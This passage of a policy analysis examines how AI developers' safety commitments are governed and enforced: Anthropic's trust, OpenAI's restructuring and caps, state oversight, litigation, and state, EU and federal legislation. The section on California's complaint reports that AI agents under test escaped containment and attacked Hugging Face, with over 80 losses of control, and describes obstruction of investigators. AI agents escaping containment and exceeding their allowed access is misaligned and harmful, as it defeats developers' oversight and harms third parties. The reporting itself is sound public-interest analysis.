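
| Step | Time needed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees advise the board to stop | Hours or days | The directors disagree |
| The trust's four directors vote to stop | A few days | One dissent, or one empty seat |
| Trustees replace directors who refuse | Days to remove them, possibly months to replace them | The launch happens first; someone withholds the extra approval |
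| Founders and employees overrule the trustees, if they have that power | Perhaps weeks, to organise a vote of the staff | Employees refuse |

If the board stopped the launch, one director changing their vote would be enough to reverse the decision at any later meeting. Shareholders could not reverse it by passing a resolution, because Delaware law leaves management to the board. The company can go to court to enforce the terms of the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. AI Lab Watch first described this power as a possible loophole, but later reported an outside opinion that it matters only if the trustees break their own rules.

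A bigger gap is that members of the public cannot enforce the trust. If the trustees did nothing while the company took a reckless risk, only the company and some of its larger investors could take them to court.

Employees can force a board to reverse a decision even when they have no legal right to overrule it. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Fortune (2026) notes that the safety-focused directors lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect a similar threat if they removed a director or chief executive whom the staff supported.

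At Anthropic, unlike under the sample ceiling, a launch goes ahead unless enough people act in time to stop it, so an empty seat or a hesitant trustee makes deployment more likely.

A charter could reverse that default. Delaware law lets a company write limits on its own powers into its charter, and if the charter requires a special majority for an action, only the same majority can repeal that requirement. A company could write the sample ceiling into its charter in this way and require the outside body's consent to amend it. The clause would also need to cover mergers, because a merger can replace the charter.

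### Companies that foundations own

Some companies have given a foundation or trust permanent control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, but about three-quarters of the votes, so nobody can buy the company without the foundation's consent. Patagonia, the American clothing company, went further in 2022, when its founder's family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a trust. An environmental non-profit owns the rest and receives the profits that the company doesn't reinvest.

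These locks protect control of the company by preventing investors from forcing a sale or voting in a board that will put quick returns first. But the foundation does not forbid Novo Nordisk to sell any particular drug, and Patagonia's trust can approve changes to the company's charter, so how careful each company is depends on the people who control it.

The people who run a controlling foundation can act quickly. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the market for obesity drugs, its controlling foundation demanded a new board. The chair and six other directors left, and within four weeks the foundation's own chair had become chair of the company. Other shareholders could complain or sell their shares, but they did not have the votes to stop it. If the foundation was wrong, it would have to correct itself or, in serious cases, be corrected by the Danish state. The state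 supervises such foundations, must approve changes to their charters and can remove their board members. Patagonia's trust has no outside shareholders to complain, and depends more heavily on its own rules and the people appointed under them.

The board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, is the usual example of a protected body whose mistakes harm someone else. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in response. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the directors could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them, which he called "an ill-considered arrangement".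 People who agreed with the boycott would not call it a mistake. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to a local firm.

Anthropic's failsafe is a sensible precaution against that kind of deadlock. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a reason to correct its own errors, because most of its wealth is in the company. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. This removes the temptation to put profit first, but it means they lose little from a bad decision, so their expertise matters more. The first five, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In October 2026 the four sitting trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

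### Pressure from investors

Roberto Tallarita doubts that a corporate structure can restrain the profit motive merely by giving power to people who have no stake in profit. Investors and employees who own shares keep pressing for returns, and independent directors gain nothing personally by resisting them. In November 2026 he discussed the share filing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including how safety precautions could last when they conflict sharply with profit. By his test, which requires both the power to enforce a mission and a strong incentive to use it, Anthropic's trustees have much of the power but little of the incentive.

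Pressure on Anthropic is unlikely to come through shareholder votes. Public investors cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold mostly or only non-voting stock. But Anthropic has promised to pay about $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing, in the year from 30 September 2026, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Zinner points out that some suppliers are also shareholders, and that their contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses its rent. He adds that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them as leverage.

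The share sale eased this pressure for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from it, more than enough to cover the first year's payments, so it could afford to delay a model by a few months. A pause lasting years would be harder to afford because the payments would continue.

The founders have money at stake too. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but each would still have more than $4 billion.

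The trust's designers had an answer to part of this objection before Anthropic went public. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so all the formal pressure on directors is to pursue profit. The trust adds what Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder", whose approval most directors need to keep their seats. Morley and colleagues also say that the founders see profit and safety as going together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme events.

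That answers the charge that directors have no reason to resist investors, but the same problem now applies to the trustees. They serve one-year terms and renew one another's terms, so a trustee who stays silent while the company takes too much risk need only satisfy the other trustees to keep the seat. The designers also defended the trust by calling it an experiment, and they kept the failsafe because few people get such a thing right at the first attempt. The failsafe also protects investors, who might not have put money into a company that trustees could run badly indefinitely.

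## Can attorneys general and courts hold a company to its mission?

Members of the public cannot sue Anthropic's trustees, but a US state can sue a charity's directors on the public's behalf. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and a charity still controls it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

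### The cap on investors' returns

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give, and limited what its investors could earn. Any profit above the limit would go to OpenAI's non-profit. In the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

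The cap on returns limited one of the company's aims, enriching its investors, but it did not restrict what the company could build or release. An investor who can still earn 100 times their money wants fast growth almost as much as one whose returns are unlimited.

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. The January 2026 court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* gives Microsoft's terms.

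| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The 20% yearly rise weakened the last cap a great deal. If it compounds, ten increases would lift $60 billion to about $370 billion, and the cap would stop only an investor whose returns grew even faster than 20% a year. The forum post adds that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the increase, so people who relied on the company's statements would have thought the cap stricter than it was.

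According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised from new investors in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a structure without caps on investors' returns. A company that depends on investors for its next round of funding will struggle to keep such caps. OpenAI's caps ended with the restructuring of October 2025, when all the owners received ordinary stock.

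OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the non-profit's new stake at 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. The non-profit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. According to the court order, investors were to receive a total "north of $250 billion" before the non-profit shared in the rest. If the figure was exactly $250 billion, and leaving aside the yearly increases and the warrant, the non-profit does better under the new terms if total profits stay below about $340 billion, and worse if they go higher. On profits of $1 trillion, it would have received $750 billion under the cap and would now receive $260 billion. The cap was designed for the possibility that AI would make its owners extraordinarily rich, and in that case it would have been worth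 most to the public.

The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the caps and the warrant for anyone to judge the exchange. It also worried, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), that the warrant gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

### What the two states obtained

OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, pressed the company to change it. In October 2025 both agreed, on conditions, not to object to a revised version. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that sets out that state's conditions.

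The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. They held 74% of the stock when the restructuring closed, so holders of about 90% of those shares would have had to vote against the Foundation. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

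On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than a PBC's ordinary one and gives a judge a clearer question to answer. But directors who want an early release for commercial reasons could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting less careful rivals take the lead.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a company director. The agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. Without that contract, outsiders cannot tell whether a release must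 wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Officials can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The agreement gives them no veto, so they have three weeks either to persuade OpenAI to drop the proposal or to go to court. The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but lists no fines or other penalties.

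### What OpenAI can still change

The table treats the company and the Foundation as separate bodies.

| Term | Who can change it | California's part |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement with California | OpenAI and California together | Must consent before it ends |
| The company's mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| Class N control | The Foundation's board, which may give it up | 21 days' notice, if this counts as a change of control |
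| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board, but the committee must keep its power to halt releases | Advance notice of material changes |
| The contract on the committee's approval right | The company and the Foundation | A copy, including any material amendments |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company | None |

The company cannot change most of these terms alone, but it can change several with the Foundation's agreement. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and the other two could object but not outvote them. The Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, so California or Delaware could sue if they surrendered control for commercial reasons. That threat is somewhat credible because the two states have already persuaded OpenAI to abandon one plan.

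The states also had the company adopt OpenAI's Charter, including the promise to assist a careful rival. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The agreement does not define "safety and security", and Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, says the company's articles do not either. A narrow reading would reduce both the committee's authority and the range of decisions in which directors must ignore money. For example, a contract to supply the military could count as a safety question or as ordinary business.

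### The first year

At first Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to add a second, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, formerly one of Anthropic's trustees. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment, accepts that the appointment met the minimum requirement about six weeks early, but says it did not meet the requirement's intent. Two finance executives who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards.

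The same critics allege that directors have conflicts of interest. Their main example is a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. They say Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Adam D'Angelo, another director, own shares in Cerebras.

When the states approved the restructuring, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in 2026 provided a little evidence. He said that his committee had formally requested delays to two models, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. He did not say publicly how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee is powerful, or that it asks only for delays the company can easily accept.

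Not For Private Gain (2026) reported this testimony in a September assessment that was otherwise mostly critical. It found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired grant-making staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The coalition wanted OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to explain what resources the committee has, when it has used its powers and how it learns of safety incidents.

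Other critics object to changes in how OpenAI words its mission. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argued in Fortune (2026) that the changes showed the company was putting profits ahead of safety. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety. But the agreement protects the mission as written in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere does not necessarily breach the agreement.

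### California's complaint and Delaware's subpoena

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had served the company with an investigative subpoena. Such a subpoena demands information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

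California sued both the company and the Foundation that month. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations.

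The complaint is based on California's unfair competition law, which covers misleading and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against dangers to the community. Both apply to any business, so California could have brought much the same case against a company that had never promised to benefit humanity.

The state probably had practical reasons for this choice. It can show that OpenAI misled people by comparing the company's public statements with what happened in its test environments. A claim that directors betrayed the mission would be harder to prove, because the state would have to establish what they considered and then answer their claim that moving quickly served humanity. Unfair competition law also provides for civil penalties, which the 2025 agreement does not. California reserved all its rights in that agreement, so it could bring a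 case about the mission later.

The mission itself remains untested, but the complaint shows how a voluntary promise can acquire legal force. A company that says it monitors its models constantly is describing its present conduct, and a state can sue if the description is misleading. Such a suit is much less useful for enforcing a promise about the future, such as a commitment to pause, because the company can openly withdraw it. A company can also reduce its legal exposure by saying less about its safeguards, although that would not protect it from the nuisance claim.

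An injunction could do more than a penalty. If a judge ordered OpenAI not to test certain models without specified containment, the order would set a fixed limit that the company could change only with the court's permission. But California would get that order only after an attack on another company, and a judge would have to decide which containment measures are good enough and when new technology makes them obsolete.

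The Foundation is among the defendants, which is awkward for anyone who hoped it would restrain the company. The agreement gave the Foundation's committee oversight of model development as well as deployment, but the committee's explicit halting power applies to releases, and OpenAI had not released the models involved. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

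### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a closed, profit-seeking business. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Because Musk also had a competing AI business, he had a strong but not purely charitable motive to enforce the alleged trust.

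OpenAI argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a charity's purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor of business law, argued similarly in Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a non-profit from converting to a for-profit.

In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Musk had standing. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in a trust, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that donors could sue to enforce the terms of their gifts, even if the money had passed through intermediaries. She left it to a trial to decide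 whether Musk had made his gifts on condition that OpenAI stay non-profit and open-source.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quotes OpenAI's lawyer, who called Musk's account "stories, not facts", but the jury decided only whether he had sued in time, not whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

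The case therefore settled very little about charitable promises. It produced one federal trial judge's interpretation of California law, which other judges may reject and a higher court could overturn. Even if other courts adopt her view, it would help donors who attached conditions to their gifts, but it would give no rights to people whom OpenAI's technology might harm.

The deadline also works poorly when a mission erodes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there, took Microsoft's money in several rounds and removed the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sued over the first step might have had too little evidence of a breach, while one who waited for the last could find that the time limit had started running years earlier. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the verdict as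 a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce non-profit rules.

Even so, the lawsuit gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had, including the terms of Microsoft's caps and Kolter's account of his committee. It also revealed private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, another founder, worried about telling Musk that they were committed to the non-profit. He wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", using a common name for a company with a social purpose. The jury made no finding about what he intended.

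### Ways to enforce a mission

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three resolve conflicts between their missions and their finances in favour of money, despite their different legal structures. The removal of OpenAI's profit cap fits her argument. The two delays that Kolter described are evidence against it if they cost the company money. Anthropic's loss of government business because it kept its limits on military use is also evidence against it.

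If a company's structure alone does not protect its mission, somebody has to enforce that mission. The OpenAI case shows several ways to do this, each with a serious weakness.

| Means of enforcement | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law | The attorney general | Reaches the company mainly through the Foundation, whose directors can defend most decisions as serving the mission |
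| The 2025 agreement | California | No listed penalties; key terms undefined or unpublished |
| Unfair competition and nuisance law | California | Protects the public from deception and danger, whatever the company's mission |
| A donor's lawsuit | Donors who attached conditions to their gifts | Short deadline; few donors can afford it |
| Class N shares | The Foundation's board | Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
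| Disclosure rules for a share sale | The federal securities regulator | Protects investors, and only by informing them |

Bracy and Aguilar want the securities regulator to delay OpenAI's planned share sale until the company explains the risks of its structure. They warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. Selling the stake but keeping control might be better for the mission, because a Foundation with little money in the company would lose less by stopping a release.

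The attorneys general have the broadest powers, but they also have other interests. California's agreement opens by citing OpenAI's contribution to the state's economy of thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year. One concession the state won was that OpenAI would keep its headquarters there. California still sued a year later. But a state that wants a company to stay and grow has a reason to be lenient, and the company has some leverage if it can threaten to leave.

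## Can legislation bind companies without freezing the rules?

California's case against OpenAI rests on laws that apply to any business, but legislators have also begun to write laws specifically for frontier developers. California and New York require a company to follow a safety policy it wrote itself. The European Union sets results that companies must achieve and leaves the methods to a code and technical standards, which are easier to revise than a statute. Bills before the US Congress would let a regulator stop a model.

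### California makes companies follow their own policies

Lawmakers have come closest to agreeing on requiring companies to write and publish a safety framework, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank paper on state and international rules. California was the first US state to impose this requirement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and places the heaviest duties on frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

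Such a company must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the framework must cover, among other subjects, the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but the company chooses its own thresholds and decides which safeguards are enough.

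California's law requires a company to review its framework every year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model for 60 days before release. If it releases a model after 20 days, it has broken the law and the state attorney general can sue. But it can legally release the same model on the same day if it first changes the promise to 20 days and publishes the change in time. Outsiders might learn of the new promise only after the model is on sale. Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to take effect two years after they were announced, but SB 53 apparently allows a change to take effect a month before it is announced.

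SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and it did not require the company to keep that commitment. The law does bar a company from leaving a promise on its website while ignoring it, and from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It also makes unannounced revisions riskier, which matters because Zhu found that companies often fail to mention important changes to their frameworks.

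The penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. In the earlier invented example, the penalty had to exceed $8 billion to deter an early release.

A lawsuit could do more damage to a company's reputation than to its finances. People argued over whether Anthropic had reversed its commitment in February, but a court's finding that a company had broken its own framework would be much harder to dispute. A court could make that finding only if the promise was still in the framework when the company acted against it.

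### New York adds a rule-making office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was more distinctive before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

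According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the largest developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by a factor of ten, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test. Better algorithms will not make the revenue test obsolete, but the test does not cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing.

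Unlike California, New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office can require every framework to include certain safeguards, and does so, companies will no longer be free to remove them. If it deals only with forms and deadlines, companies will be able to revise their promises much as they can in California.

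### Europe sets the result and leaves the method open

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

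Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework and assesses each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines tiers of risk, decides which tiers are acceptable, and may go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. It then reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter lists specific security measures but lets a company replace them with others that achieve the same objective. A company can therefore adopt a better way to protect its weights without waiting for anyone to amend the law.

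The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by following the Code or by other adequate means. Formal European standards are meant to replace the Code for this purpose eventually.

The EU's rules have three layers, and different people can change each one. A company can revise its framework, but has to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The experts and officials responsible for the Code can update it. Only the EU's legislature can change the duties in the Act. If a company weakens its framework or stops following the Code, its legal duty to reduce systemic risks stays the same. In California, however, a company that weakens its framework also reduces its legal duty.

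The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear how strictly it will read a phrase like "acceptable risk".

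That phrase is also the weak point of the Code, because each company proposes its own definition. The Commission can reject a definition as inadequate, but it needs enough expertise to argue with the people who built the model.

### Who could stop a model under the federal bills

Three proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

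Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet government standards.

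Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting. The table includes the bill for comparison.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government, through the Commerce Department | When it finds a model dangerous | Independent verifiers |
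| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Before any release it has not approved | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic's draft | The government | Only when there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from one of three causes | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |

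These triggers would produce different results in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, such a model would stay unreleased until the regulator was satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release it, because ambiguous evidence would rarely prove an imminent risk. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts would leave more to officials' judgement, though the SAFE AI Act would give them a standard to apply.

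Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as California's SB 53, but to limit when the government may act rather than to define the risks a company must plan for. The draft covers three causes of harm: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. On that description, the government could not block a model for helping people make chemical weapons.

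The power to test models before release is also weaker than it sounds if the tester cannot block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a different federal proposal for this reason. The proposal would have made companies submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, but CAISI could not have blocked a release, and companies could have gone ahead once a deadline passed. If companies submitted 24 models a year and CAISI could finish only 15 evaluations in time, the other 9 would reach the public untested.

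### Limits on speed

In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He calls this an early outline.

Unlike a power to block releases, his speed limit, a 60- to 90-day wait before a significantly more powerful model is used to help build the next one, would not require an official to prove that the model was dangerous. The model's capability alone would trigger the wait. Someone would still have to decide what counts as significantly more powerful, and a company that wanted to avoid the wait would have a reason to describe its new model as a modest improvement.

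Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to this. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under the quoted wording, a company might propose its own bound, as it writes its own framework in California, but CAISI would decide whether it needed one.

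### Why a company might promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a company's framework contains 40 specific promises, each with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year. The company can expect two breaches a year, for which SB 53 would allow fines of at most $2 million. If its lawyers made half the promises too vague to breach, using phrases such as "where appropriate", the expected fines would fall to at most $1 million.

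Fines that small give companies only a weak incentive to dilute their frameworks, though bad publicity and legal costs add to it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a single 90-day breach could cost $90 million. Penalties that large would give companies a stronger incentive to keep their promises, but also to make those promises vague.

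Companies can also divide their promises between documents so that practices that go beyond the law, like some of OpenAI's, stay voluntary. A legislature can limit this problem by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, as the EU has tried to do. Higher penalties then discourage companies from breaching the minimum, and companies cannot avoid it by rewriting their frameworks.

### Federal law and the states

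Companies would rather obey one national rule than many state rules, and early federal proposals offered them a single rule through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

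When several states have their own AI laws, a company that wants weaker rules has to persuade several legislatures. If federal law preempts those laws, the company has to persuade only Congress, and a state that sees a new danger cannot respond with its own law. Without preemption, though, one state can pass a badly designed rule that companies may then apply nationwide because they cannot easily build a separate model for each state.

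Congress has moved away from preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to three functions, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to it in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. By December, none of the three bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, presented this as a merit, saying it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic's draft would preempt some state laws.

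### Who influences the rules

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might even make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that passing a weak law could use up the political will for a strong one. Before his article appeared, Anthropic had told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies that it had been urging on legislators since June. In his essay about a month later, Amodei asked for limits on the pace of development, which go well beyond a power to block models that pose an imminent risk. The company's public position is therefore stricter than the worst reading of the draft suggests, though legislators vote on the text of a bill.

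In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would stop a company from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to favor the company.

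Giving the power to officials creates a different risk, because the Commerce Secretary is a political appointee who serves at the president's pleasure. In February 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An administration that could also withhold approval for Anthropic's next model would have had much more leverage in that dispute. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder, but would also slow justified decisions. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, but they also want an emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger", when there may be no time for due process.

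### When the law is slower than the technology

Legislation is slow at every stage. The RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Only the emergency power to halt models would begin almost at once. Definitions take time too. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

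Legislators can reduce the risk of freezing the rules by delegating technical updates. Under SB 53, companies update the technical content themselves. The EU relies on its Code of Practice for this, and the SAFE AI Act would rely on CAISI. Each choice makes the rules faster to change and gives more power to whoever changes them.

Dean Ball would delegate regulation to private bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a central government regulator is unlikely to adapt fast enough. He gives the example of laws that define frontier models by a technical threshold. Many of those thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and internal models.

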